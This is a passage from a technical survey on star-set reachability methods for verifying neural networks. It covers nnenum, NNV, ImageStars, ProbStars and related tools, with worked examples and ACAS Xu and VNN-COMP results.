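No set of this kind could bring the second column below 1,886, the number of LPs for neurons whose input really can take both signs. The hexatope and octatope come fairly close to this limit, but they need so many LPs for shrinking that the total rises. In all seven cases, the octatope required more LPs overall than the star alone, and the zonotope that never shrinks required the fewest. This fits the earlier result that shrinking by a formula works better than shrinking by LPs.

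Some of the work on octatopes was probably unnecessary. With five variables, a box has 10 inequalities, a hexatope has up to 30 and an octatope has up to 50. Shrinking the hexatope took three times as many LPs as shrinking the zonotope, which matches these counts, but shrinking the octatope took nine times as many instead of the expected five. The program may have solved the LPs for each pair of variables twice. Without the duplicates, the octatope would still need far more LPs than the zonotope.

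The flow algorithm did not solve individual problems faster either. For property 4 on network 2,7, a flow solver from the Python library networkx took about 1.9 milliseconds per problem, 11 times as long as the commercial LP solver Gurobi, and failed on 0.65 per cent of them because of numerical errors. Gurobi is highly optimised and the flow solver is not, so the comparison reflects the software more than the algorithms. But the LPs in this benchmark have only five variables, so even a better algorithm would have little advantage.

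Later versions of nnenum can also track one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, and can use Gurobi in place of the free LP solver GLPK, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that n2v, a newer program by another group, handles its LPs in batches.

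## Mixing exact splitting with over-approximation

Exact enumeration follows every path through the network, even when the property holds by a wide margin and a rough estimate would prove it. nnenum's other mode tries such an estimate first and splits only where the estimate fails. The estimate can also be a star. At an unstable neuron, the program then covers both cases with a single, slightly larger set instead of splitting.

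### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z to a neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Over this interval, the graph of ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Tran and colleagues add this triangle to a star (c, V, P) with m variables. At an unstable neuron i, the program does the following:

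1. It finds l and u by solving two LPs over P.
2. It introduces a new variable αₘ₊₁ for the neuron's output. It sets entry i of c and row i of V to zero, then gives V a new column with a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere, so that coordinate i now equals αₘ₊₁.
3. It adds the three inequalities to P, with αₘ₊₁ in place of y and cᵢ + Vᵢα (using the old row i) in place of z.

The third inequality becomes

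αₘ₊₁ − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l).

(The published pseudocode has a different right-hand side, apparently a misprint.)

Only unstable neurons need approximation. The program carries a single star from input to output however many of them there are, but that star keeps growing, so the LPs take longer to solve from layer to layer. For ACAS Xu, the star can reach 305 variables and 910 inequalities, compared with 5 and 310 for an exact star.

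A zonotope is faster to handle but fits less closely. It must cover the two segments with a parallelogram, and the smallest such parallelogram has area |l|u, twice that of the triangle. DeepPoly keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower lines.

### Four answers for the running example

In the two-neuron network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so the upper line of each triangle is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two gives

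y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. Suppose the rule is that y must not exceed 2.5.

| Method | Range of y | Proves that y is at most 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | no |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | no |
| Star with triangles | [0, 3] | no |
| Exact splitting | [0, 2] | yes |

Unlike the intervals, the triangles keep the link between z₁ and z₂, but they still allow outputs that the neurons cannot produce. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangles allow each to output 1.5.

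The zonotope has the same upper limit as the star here and is worse only at the lower end. In Tran and colleagues' tests on digit classifiers, zonotopes, DeepPoly and stars also proved the same amount of pixel noise harmless when the network had one hidden layer. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, stars proved about 20 per cent more noise harmless than zonotopes, probably because the error from the zonotope's looser fit adds up over the layers.

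### How far a single star gets

Tran and colleagues also tried the three approximations on the 17 safe ACAS Xu cases from their test of exact stars. The approximate star proved 16 of them safe, DeepPoly 6 and the zonotope 5. The approximate star took about 6 seconds in most cases on one core, and the zonotope about a tenth of a second.

Those 17 cases were unusually favourable. When Bak and colleagues ran the approximate star on all 180 cases of properties 1 to 4, it verified only 68. Some of the others are real violations, which no over-approximation can prove safe. The results in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) imply that about 134 of the cases are safe, so a single star verifies roughly half of the safe cases.

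It did not save much time on that half either, because nnenum's exact mode was also quick on all 68 cases. The largest difference was on property 3 and network 3,3, where exact enumeration took 3.1 seconds and the single star took 1.2 seconds.

Approximation is more useful when a program can refine it. Neurify, a verifier by another group, bounds the neurons with intervals and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Bak and colleagues compared it with exact enumeration on the remaining properties. Neurify was faster on the two parts of property 6, taking 3 seconds and 1 second while exact enumeration took 67 and 76. Exact enumeration was faster on property 9, taking 88 seconds while Neurify took 393. In a 2020 talk, Bak concluded that neither splitting nor over-approximating a neuron is always best, and that the hard part is choosing between them.

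### Splitting only where the estimate fails

The standard way to combine exact splitting with over-approximation is abstraction refinement, which over-approximates everything and, if the result is inconclusive, makes one part exact and tries again. Bak reported in 2021 that applying this directly to neural networks makes verification slower because the approximation errors cascade.

Suppose we add a second layer to the running example, with a neuron whose input is y − 2.5. The true y never exceeds 2, so this neuron is always off. But the triangles allow y to reach 3, so its input seems to range from −2.5 to 0.5, and the program treats the neuron as unstable. If the program relaxes this neuron too, it passes more error on to the next layer. If it splits instead, it creates an "on" branch that no real input reaches, and it cannot detect this from the relaxed constraints.

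nnenum avoids the problem by following the exact enumeration and approximating only what lies ahead. Bak introduced this idea in 2020 as execution-guided overapproximation. The stars on the waiting list are always exact. Before splitting one, the program makes a temporary copy and pushes it through the rest of the network with over-approximations.

- If the resulting set misses the unsafe set, every input in the star is safe, and the program drops the star without splitting it.
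- If the resulting set touches the unsafe set, the program throws the copy away, splits the exact star at its next unstable neuron and tries again on each half.

If the unsafe set in the example is y ≥ 2.5, the first estimate's maximum of 3 doesn't rule it out, so the program splits the square at the first neuron. On the half where that neuron is off, y is at most (z₂ + 2)/2, which never exceeds 2, so this half is safe. On the other half, the estimate is z₁ + (z₂ + 2)/2, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The program splits this half at the second neuron, which leaves no approximation in either piece. The maximum of y is 2 on both pieces, so the network never reaches the unsafe set.

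The program finishes with three pieces instead of four. If the rule forbade only outputs of 3.5 or more, the first estimate would be enough to verify it without any split, while exact enumeration would still visit all four pieces.

Bak's documentation lists the available approximations as three types of zonotope and the star with triangles. Having several types of zonotope can be useful because a parallelogram around the ReLU can have different slopes. With slope 0 it is the interval box, which gives [0, 4] in the running example, while the smallest parallelogram gives [−1, 3]. Since y must lie in both ranges, it lies in [0, 3], which is as tight as the star's range and needs no LP. The linear bounds added to nnenum in 2024 also avoid LPs.

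### Why the answer is still complete

The program drops a star only when a set containing all its outputs does not intersect the unsafe set, so it never drops a violation. Every inconclusive estimate leads to a split, which fixes the state of one more neuron. After at most 300 splits on an ACAS Xu path, no unstable neuron is left, so the estimate is exact and gives a definite answer. At worst, the program visits every path that exact enumeration would visit and makes an inconclusive estimate at each split. A binary tree has one fewer split than it has leaves, so there are fewer inconclusive estimates than paths, but each one can take a long time to compute because it runs through all the remaining layers.

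An approximate set can cause a false alarm, so the program has to run any suspected violation through the actual network before reporting it. nnenum can also search for violations with standard adversarial attacks, which adjust an input step by step to make the network fail.

The mixed method does not produce the exact reachable set. For each star it drops early, it shows only that the outputs avoid one particular unsafe set. Tran and colleagues point out that an exact reachable set can be reused to check several properties with the same input set. Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu share an input set, so exact enumeration could check both against one stored result, while the mixed method has to run twice.

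### Results in competitions

In 2020, at the first VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, teams ran their own tools and reported the results. According to Bak's documentation, nnenum was the only tool that solved every ACAS Xu case, and it took less than 10 seconds on each. The exact mode had taken 5,948 seconds to find the violation of property 7.

In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of similar price, with a limit of 116 seconds per ACAS Xu case. On ACAS Xu, nnenum came first, proving 138 properties and finding 47 violations out of 186 cases. Three other tools solved as many cases, so nnenum won on speed. The table compares nnenum with the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

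| Benchmark, 2021 | Inputs | Solved by nnenum | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 185 | 185 |
| Digit classifiers (mnistfc) | 784 | 47 | 70 |
| Colour images (cifar2020) | 3,072 | 75 | 190 |
| Colour images, selected to be hard (oval21) | 3,072 | 3 | 14 |

The gap on images is consistent with exact enumeration. With hundreds of inputs, the estimates fail more often, and each failure starts a search through a much larger tree. In the overall competition, nnenum came eighth of twelve, partly because scores were summed over all nine benchmarks and it entered only four.

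nnenum did better once it supported more kinds of network. For 2022, Bak added a conversion that rewrites max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, as ReLU layers. This let nnenum run on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, rank nnenum fourth of eleven, with 515 cases solved and no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN won again, with 950 solved. The three tools ahead of nnenum all used graphics processors, which nnenum does not use. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, rank it fourth of eight.

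These results provide little evidence about exact enumeration on its own, because the competition version of nnenum approximates wherever it can. They do show that a star-based program can perform about as well as the best verifiers on networks with few inputs.

### Letting a false alarm choose the neuron

nnenum splits in the order in which it meets the neurons. Counterexample-guided refinement uses the failed estimate itself to decide what to make exact.

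When the triangles give a maximum of 3 in the running example, the LP solver also returns a point that reaches it, such as the input (1, 0) with both neurons at 1.5. Running the network on (1, 0) gives an output of 2, so this is a false alarm. Comparing the values neuron by neuron traces the error to the first neuron, which should output 1, not 1.5. The program makes that neuron exact and repeats the analysis. The next false alarm comes from the corner (1, 1), where the first neuron is now correct but the second outputs 1 instead of 0, so the program makes the second neuron exact next.

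Link developed a method that mixes exact and approximate steps for star sets in a 2025 bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, using the C++ library HyPro. The first pass approximates as many steps as possible, and later passes make a step exact if approximating it introduced a false counterexample. The aim is a complete method that is faster than exact analysis.

NeVer2, from the University of Genoa and the University of Kent, also refines stars, but it picks the next neuron without tracing a false alarm. As Brix and colleagues describe it, the program uses linear bounds to find the unstable neurons, then checks whether the approximate output touches the unsafe set. If so, it looks for a real counterexample and splits at another neuron if it finds none. It favours either neurons in early layers, whose errors affect everything after them, or neurons whose relaxation has a large area.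 For a triangle, this area is |l|u/2, so a neuron that ranges from −2 to 2 comes before one that ranges from −0.1 to 2. The search is complete unless the user limits its time or depth. NeVer2 came sixth in 2024.

### Cutting the input space along a neuron's boundary

Some verifiers refine their estimates by splitting the input box instead of fixing neurons as active or inactive. ReluVal, which uses intervals, halves the range of one input at a time. This is simple, but axis-aligned cuts may never determine a neuron's state.

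Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y and so never exceeds 1. Linear bounds give a maximum of 3/2. After n halvings of x, the bound on the strip next to x = 1 is still

1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1),

which is always more than 1. The second neuron switches along the diagonal y = x, and every such strip still contains part of the diagonal.

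Their program, DCut, cuts along the diagonal instead. It bounds a neuron's input from below by s(x) and from above by t(x), both linear functions of the network's inputs. It then divides the current region into up to three parts. The neuron is on where s(x) ≥ 0, off where t(x) ≤ 0, and undetermined in between. For an exact star, s and t are the same function, so there is no middle part.

The bounding method works only on boxes, so DCut rotates the coordinates until one axis is perpendicular to the cut and finds a box around each part. Finding these boxes requires only small LPs, whose variables are the network's inputs and whose constraints are the input limits and the cuts so far. In the example, the rotated box alone still gives an upper bound of 3/2. The proof succeeds because DCut also records that the second neuron is on above the diagonal and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates,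 where the output is x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut examined fewer subproblems in 93.5 per cent of the cases. For one case of property 3, it proved 64 subproblems safe, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 per cent, because its LPs take longer than ReluVal's interval arithmetic. DCut is sound, but unlike nnenum it may never finish, since the middle part can remain undecided after every cut.

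## The NNV toolbox, its extensions and other star-set tools

nnenum takes ReLU networks and answers whether a property holds. NNV (Neural Network Verification), an open-source MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, accepts many more kinds of network and also returns the reachable sets themselves. Its first version offered exact and approximate star analysis side by side. Most of what later versions added works only with approximation or random sampling.

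### What goes in and what comes out

A user gives NNV a network, an input set, a property and the name of a method. Since version 2.0, NNV reads networks in ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks between programs, and properties in VNNLIB, a format that many verifiers share. The toolbox has two main modules. The computation engine computes the reachable sets layer by layer, and the analyzer then checks the resulting sets against the property, plots them and looks for counterexamples.

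NNV's exact mode returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the approximate mode cannot prove safety, the falsifier runs the system on random inputs, and NNV reports "unsafe" if any run violates the safety property and "unknown" otherwise. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, NNV first searched for counterexamples in that competition with a fixed number of simulations, then chose an exact or approximate method to suit the size of the benchmark.

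In *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) let users of the approximate mode trade accuracy for speed by choosing what share of the LPs to replace with quick estimates. They tested several shares on property 3 of ACAS Xu, which holds on 42 of the 45 networks. The times they report appear to be averages per network.

| Method | Networks proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate star, all LPs | 29 | 0.64 s |
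| 25 per cent of LPs skipped | 8 | 0.62 s |
| 50 per cent skipped | 2 | 0.57 s |
| 75 per cent skipped | 1 | 0.38 s |
| All skipped | 0 | 0.03 s |
| Exact star, 8 cores | 42 | 522 s |

Skipping a quarter of the LPs cut the running time by about 3 per cent but lost 21 of the 29 proofs. Looser bounds probably make more neurons look unstable, and each of those neurons adds a variable to the star, so the remaining LPs get bigger.

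The exact mode proved everything but took about 800 times as long as the approximate star, so with a time limit it can prove fewer cases. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) allowed 15 minutes per case on 20 cases of property 3. The exact mode proved 8 safe and timed out on 9, while the approximate star proved 10 in under a second each.

### Three versions

| Version | Networks added | Other additions |
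|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2020) | Feed-forward and convolutional networks, control loops | Safety and robustness checks |
| 2.0 (2023) | Recurrent networks, segmentation networks, neural ODEs | Skipping LPs, leaky ReLU, ONNX and VNNLIB files |
| NNV3 (2026) | Graph networks, video and 3D-image networks, time-series networks with inputs of varying length | Uncertain weights, fairness, probabilistic guarantees |

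A recurrent network keeps a hidden state from one time step to the next. NNV 2.0 has an exact and an approximate method for recurrent networks with ReLUs, and both work without unrolling the network into one long feed-forward network. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so NNV computes how many pixels keep their correct label under an attack. A neural ODE contains a layer whose values follow a differential equation for a fixed time. If the equation is linear, the layer is an affine map and maps a star to another star. For nonlinear equations, NNV uses CORA, a separate reachability toolbox, to compute over-approximations.

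The next table lists the kind of result NNV gives for each main layer and mode.

| Layer or mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation | Exact, without splitting |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, saturating linear units, max pooling | Exact with splitting, over-approximate without |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Over-approximate |
| Control loop with a linear plant in discrete time | Exact or over-approximate |
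| Control loop with a nonlinear plant | Over-approximate |
| Video and graph networks | Exact in linear layers, over-approximate at ReLUs in the published tests |
| Uncertain weights | Exact for one uncertain layer and one fixed input, as far as that layer's output; otherwise over-approximate |
| Conformal mode | Probabilistic |

### Images as stars

An image is a grid of numbers with a height, a width and one or more colour channels. A program could flatten it into a long vector and use an ordinary star, but convolutional layers work on the grid. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, therefore replaced the centre of the star with an image c, called the anchor, and the columns of the basis matrix with generator images v₁, …, vₘ. An ImageStar is the set of images

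c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

For example, to let one pixel vary by up to 2 in either direction, the user takes the original image as the anchor and adds one generator that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, with a coefficient α₁ between −2 and 2.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the filter's weights, sums the products and adds a bias. This is an affine map, so the program applies the whole layer to the anchor and the layer without its bias to each generator. The predicate stays the same, and the result is exact. Average pooling replaces each small window with its mean, and batch normalisation in a trained network rescales each channel by fixed numbers. Both are also affine, so the program handles them the same way.

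Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and which pixel is largest can depend on α. In Tran and colleagues' example, a 2 × 2 window contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, where α lies between −2 and 2. The first pixel is the largest if α ≥ −1, and the second if α ≤ −1. The exact method makes two copies of the ImageStar, adds one of these inequalities to each, and uses the corresponding pixel as the window's output.

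If any of the p pixels in a window could be the largest, the window can multiply the number of sets by p. A 2 × 2 pooling layer on a single 28 × 28 channel has 196 windows, so it can produce up to 4¹⁹⁶ (about 10¹¹⁸) sets. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the candidates by computing the exact range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 layer with 32 channels would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per LP. Their program instead rules out most pixels with quick estimates and solves LPs only for the rest.

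The approximate method keeps one set and introduces a new variable β for the window's maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. The upper bound of 6 is the highest value any pixel in the window can reach. This bound is loose because at α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β may still be 6. With this method, NNV could analyse the image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, though only for small sets of images derived from known attacks.

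### Video, graphs and uncertain weights

NNV3 extends the same construction to other kinds of data. Each star has an anchor, generators of the same shape, and linear inequalities on the generators' coefficients. The new kinds of star differ in what the anchor and generators are, but they all share the code that propagates sets through linear layers.

A VolumeStar represents videos or 3D scans, so its anchor has a fourth dimension for the frames. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved that the classification of seven videos was robust to pixel brightness changes of up to 3/255. It returned "unknown" for the other three because of over-approximation.

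A GraphStar represents data attached to the nodes and edges of a graph, such as the substations and power lines of an electricity grid. In each layer of a graph network, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. For a basic graph convolutional network, the layer computes

H′ = ReLU(ÂHW),

where H has one row of features per node, Â is a fixed matrix that describes the connections, and W contains the weights. Multiplying by Â and W is linear, so only the ReLU requires splitting or approximation. If the edges' features are uncertain too, their generators join the list.

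The number of ReLUs rules out exact analysis. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, count 160 ReLUs per node in a three-layer network that also uses edge features, or 18,880 for a grid with 118 nodes. Information travels one step along the graph per layer, so checking one node requires only the nodes within three steps, typically 15 to 35 of them. That leaves at least 2,400 ReLUs, and the program relaxes the unstable ones.

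On the task of predicting cascading failures in a 24-node power grid, GraphStars proved 99 of 100 predictions robust and CORA proved 86, but CORA was about 12 times as fast. The set-up may be flawed, because the paper defines robustness for perturbations that can change each node separately but describes an input set with only one variable per feature, shared by all nodes. In that set, the power at all nodes rises or falls together. If the code follows this description, the proofs cover only a small part of the perturbations in the definition, and the smaller set might explain some of GraphStars' lead over CORA.

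ModelStar deals with uncertain weights, which arise when a company rounds a network's weights to save memory or when hardware develops faults. Suppose each weight of one layer may differ from its stored value by a small amount, collected in a matrix Δ. For a fixed input x, the layer computes

(W + Δ)x + b = (Wx + b) + Δx,

which is affine in the entries of Δ. These entries can serve as the variables α, and the star that leaves the layer is exact. If x varies as well, the formula contains products of two variables, which linear inequalities cannot describe exactly. The same happens if a second layer is uncertain, because its input already varies. NNV3 then over-approximates.

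Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. They let the weights of the fourth layer vary by 0.2 per cent of the layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept their classification, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. Both methods over-approximate, so these counts are lower limits, and the true count could be anything from 69 to 100. An exact answer would require splitting at the later ReLUs, where the uncertain weights produce a set with up to 256 dimensions, compared with five in ACAS Xu. ModelStar also does not represent the fixed-point arithmetic that many compressed networks use.

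### A controller in a loop

A network that controls a machine acts on it again and again, and each action affects the next input. The machine and its surroundings are called the plant. In the simplest case, the plant is linear and changes in discrete time steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, with uₜ = f(xₜ),

where xₜ is the state, such as positions and speeds, and f is the controller. An exact star analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and lets α identify the initial state throughout. In each piece that comes out of the controller, both the state c + Vα and the control e + Gα are affine functions of the same α. The next state is therefore

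(Ac + Be) + (AV + BG)α,

which is another star with the same predicate.

Sharing α between state and control matters because it preserves the dependence between them. For example, a controller may compute u = ReLU(x) and a plant x − u, with x starting between −1 and 1. The next state is 0 if x is positive and x otherwise, so the exact result is [−1, 0]. A method that stored only the ranges of x and u, [−1, 1] and [0, 1], would get [−2, 1], and the error would grow at every step. *NNV* gives this as the reason ordinary polyhedra work badly in control loops.

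But the controller processes every piece again at the next time step and may split it further. If it splits each piece into k parts at every step, T steps produce kᵀ pieces.

NNV's main example is a car with adaptive cruise control. Its controller has five layers of 20 ReLUs and acts every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next 5 seconds the controlled car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at its current speed behind it. Those 5 seconds contain 50 time steps, so even if exact analysis split each set into only two at every step, it could produce 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 10¹⁵. The true number would be lower because small sets are less likely to need splitting. The published verdicts for this example came from the approximate star method.

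With the linear plant, the system was safe if the car ahead started at 27 metres per second or more and unsafe at lower starting speeds. Adding a friction term made the plant nonlinear, and the system was then unsafe at every speed tested. The developers had trained the controller on the frictionless version, and the result surprised them because the friction coefficient was only 0.0001. The nonlinear plant also took longer to analyse, 346 seconds instead of 10 for the highest range of speeds.

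### HyPro and other activation functions

The C++ library HyPro contains an independent implementation of the star algorithms. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends it to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Suppose the function equals mᵢx + sᵢ on its i-th interval. The program cuts the star at the ends of the intervals. In each part, it multiplies the neuron's row of V and entry of c by mᵢ, then adds sᵢ to that entry. It discards the empty parts.

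ReLU and leaky ReLU each have two pieces. Hard tanh has three because it returns its input between a lower and an upper limit and is constant outside them. The unit step jumps from one constant to another, so its two pieces have different values at the boundary. A program that includes this boundary in both halves, as it can with ReLU, adds outputs that the network may never produce.

As a check, Antal and colleagues ran all 90 cases of ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4 twice, once with the special rule for ReLU and once with the general rule. Both runs gave the same number of stars and the same verdict in every case. They could not run NNV for comparison because they had no MATLAB licence. On eight threads, HyPro's exact mode took an average of 279 seconds for property 3 and 98 seconds for property 4. NNV 2.0's times on a different machine were 522 and 90 seconds.

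HyPro also accepts unbounded input sets. The exact method cuts an unbounded star just like a bounded one, so it needs no change, but the approximate method needs new rules. For instance, if a neuron's input has a lower bound l < 0 but no upper bound, the upper side of the triangle becomes y ≤ x − l.

Antal and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu by removing the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed in property 4. Unlimited speed is unrealistic, so this is purely a stress test. The results below are for network 3,5, with exact analysis on eight threads and approximate analysis on one.

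| Method | Speed limited | Speed unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | safe, 3,630 stars, 49 s | safe, 6,444 stars, 102 s |
| Approximate | safe, 23 s | no proof, 473 s |

The exact method was faster than the approximation in most of the unlimited cases. It proved seven of the 13 networks safe, while the approximation proved none. A cut usually leaves only one half unbounded, so most exact pieces soon become ordinary polytopes. The approximate star is never cut, so it stays unbounded, and every relaxed neuron adds another unbounded variable.

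The exact method also did better on eight drone controllers, each with 12 inputs and two properties to verify. It proved nine of the 16 cases safe and three unsafe, and timed out on the other four, which involved larger networks, while the approximation proved none.

### StarV: sparse stars and probabilities

An ImageStar can take up a lot of memory because each generator is a full-size image. The first convolutional layer of VGG16 turns a 224 × 224 image into 64 channels, or 3.2 million numbers. If an attacker can change 3,000 pixels independently, storing the 3,000 generators takes about 77 gigabytes. Almost all these numbers are zero, since one pixel affects only a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in each channel.

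In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues present a Python tool that reimplements much of NNV's star analysis and can store only the nonzero entries of an ImageStar. They tested VGG16 on a computer with 126 gigabytes of memory, changing each attacked pixel by at most a thousandth of one brightness level. With 200 attacked pixels, ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory in both NNV and StarV, while the sparse version finished in 11 minutes. It handled 3,000 pixels in just over two hours. nnenum took 12 minutes for 200 pixels but reached the 12-hour limit with 1,000. The StarV results are over-approximate. The final star for 200 pixels has 358 variables, which shows that the analysis added some, and exact analysis never does.

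StarV also computes the probability of a violation. It assumes that the variables α follow a Gaussian distribution truncated at the limits of the input set. Tran and colleagues call a star with this distribution a ProbStar. Exact splitting divides the values of α among the pieces, so the probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of the parts that lead to unsafe outputs. To save time, StarV can drop pieces whose probability falls below a threshold, and it then returns lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

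On ACAS Xu network 1,6, which violates property 2, the exact method found 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 contained violations. The total probability of a violation was about 9 in a million. Dropping pieces with a probability below 1 in 100,000 reduced the time from 21 minutes to 4, but the bounds on the violation probability became 4 in a million and 5 per cent, too far apart to be much use.

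Tran and colleagues also drew 10 million random inputs and estimated the probability at 0.4 in a million, which corresponds to four violations. The exact result predicts about 90. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, so either the sampling used a different distribution or the computed probability is wrong.

ProbStars also work in control loops if the plant is linear and discrete-time. StarV computed a 95.12 per cent probability that a cruise-control system meets its requirement over 50 time steps. The lower and upper bounds on this probability were equal, and the computation took 29 seconds.

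### From splitting to sampling

NNV's newest mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting error margins around predictions, instead of propagating a set through the network. It is intended for larger networks and inputs and gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's 2024 competition entry used only star sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the new method as an addition, and Ladner and colleagues list it again for 2026.

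The program trains a simpler model to imitate the network. It then runs both on a fresh random sample of inputs and records how far apart their outputs are. Finally, it computes the simpler model's reachable set and enlarges it by a margin based on those differences. In NNV3's tests, this guaranteed with at least 99.9 per cent confidence that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of producing an output inside the set.

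This takes 9,230 samples if the margin is set to the second-largest recorded error. That margin is too small only if at most one sample comes from the worst 0.1 per cent of inputs, and the chance of that is just under 0.1 per cent.

Verification time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the number of unstable neurons no longer matters. NNV3 checked three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, in about two minutes each, and all three held in this statistical sense.

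The guarantee is much weaker than a proof, because the set may leave out some outputs. For example, if violations of property 2 on ACAS Xu network 1,6 have a probability of 9 in a million, a set that misses all of them can still satisfy the 99.9 per cent guarantee. An attacker searching for a bad input, or a system that runs millions of times, could still encounter a violation.

The newer features, except fairness checking, moved away from exact analysis because they target networks with thousands of ReLUs or inputs with thousands of dimensions. NNV3's fairness check tests whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, could change a network's decision, and Tumlin and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as exact. The two networks they tested had 24 and 50 hidden neurons, fewer than the ACAS Xu networks have, and NNV3 certified 89 and 87 per cent of the cases. NNV3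 does not yet support attention layers, so it cannot analyse the transformers behind today's language models in any mode.

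## Computing every input that leads to an unsafe output

An engineer needs more than a single counterexample to repair a network or to measure how much of the input set it handles wrongly. The unsafe input set contains every input in the given set whose output is unsafe. Exact star methods compute it with almost no extra work.

### From unsafe outputs back to inputs

In exact analysis each α stands for the same input, c₀ + V₀α, from the first layer to the last, and a final star (c, V, P) gives that input's output as c + Vα. The output lies in the unsafe set {y : Cy ≤ d} exactly when

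CVα ≤ d − Cc.

To check for a violation, the verifier already adds these inequalities to P, which gives a new predicate P̄. The unsafe part of the output star is then (c, V, P̄), and the set of inputs that lead to it is (c₀, V₀, P̄), which has the same predicate but a different centre and matrix.

Tran and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let the final stars be (cᵢ, Vᵢ, Pᵢ), and let P̄ᵢ be Pᵢ with the unsafe set's inequalities added. The network is safe if and only if no P̄ᵢ has a solution. Otherwise, the complete unsafe input set is the union of the stars (c₀, V₀, P̄ᵢ) for which P̄ᵢ has a solution. This union contains exactly the unsafe inputs, because the final stars cover every input and give its true output.

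In the running example, suppose the rule forbids outputs of 1.5 or more. The four final stars give the following results.

| First, second neuron | Added inequality | Unsafe inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2α₁ ≥ 1.5 | trapezoid with corners (0.75, ±0.75) and (1, ±1) | 0.4375 |
| on, off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 | triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1) | 0.0625 |
| off, on | α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1.5 | triangle with corners (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75) and (1, −1) | 0.0625 |
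| off, off | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none | 0 |

The three pieces have a total area of 0.5625, about 14 per cent of the square's area of 4. They join along the right-hand side of the square, but the combined shape is not convex. The inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both give 1.5, while their midpoint, (0.5, 0), gives 1. So no single polytope can describe the unsafe input set, even for a network with two neurons.

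Tran and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu network 2,8 with the input set of property 4 (numbered 3 in their paper). The network satisfies that property, so they made up another rule, which forbids a clear-of-conflict score of at least 15.8 together with a strong-right score of at most 15.09. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 reach the forbidden region. With the reachable set already stored, the program built the unsafe input set in 0.99 seconds. Verifying property 4 on the same network took 31 seconds on 90 cores.

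A program that computes only the unsafe inputs can also skip much of the exact computation by dropping safe stars early, as nnenum's mixed mode does. But it must continue after the first violation and split every remaining star until the star's outputs are exact.

### Why a single approximate star is not enough

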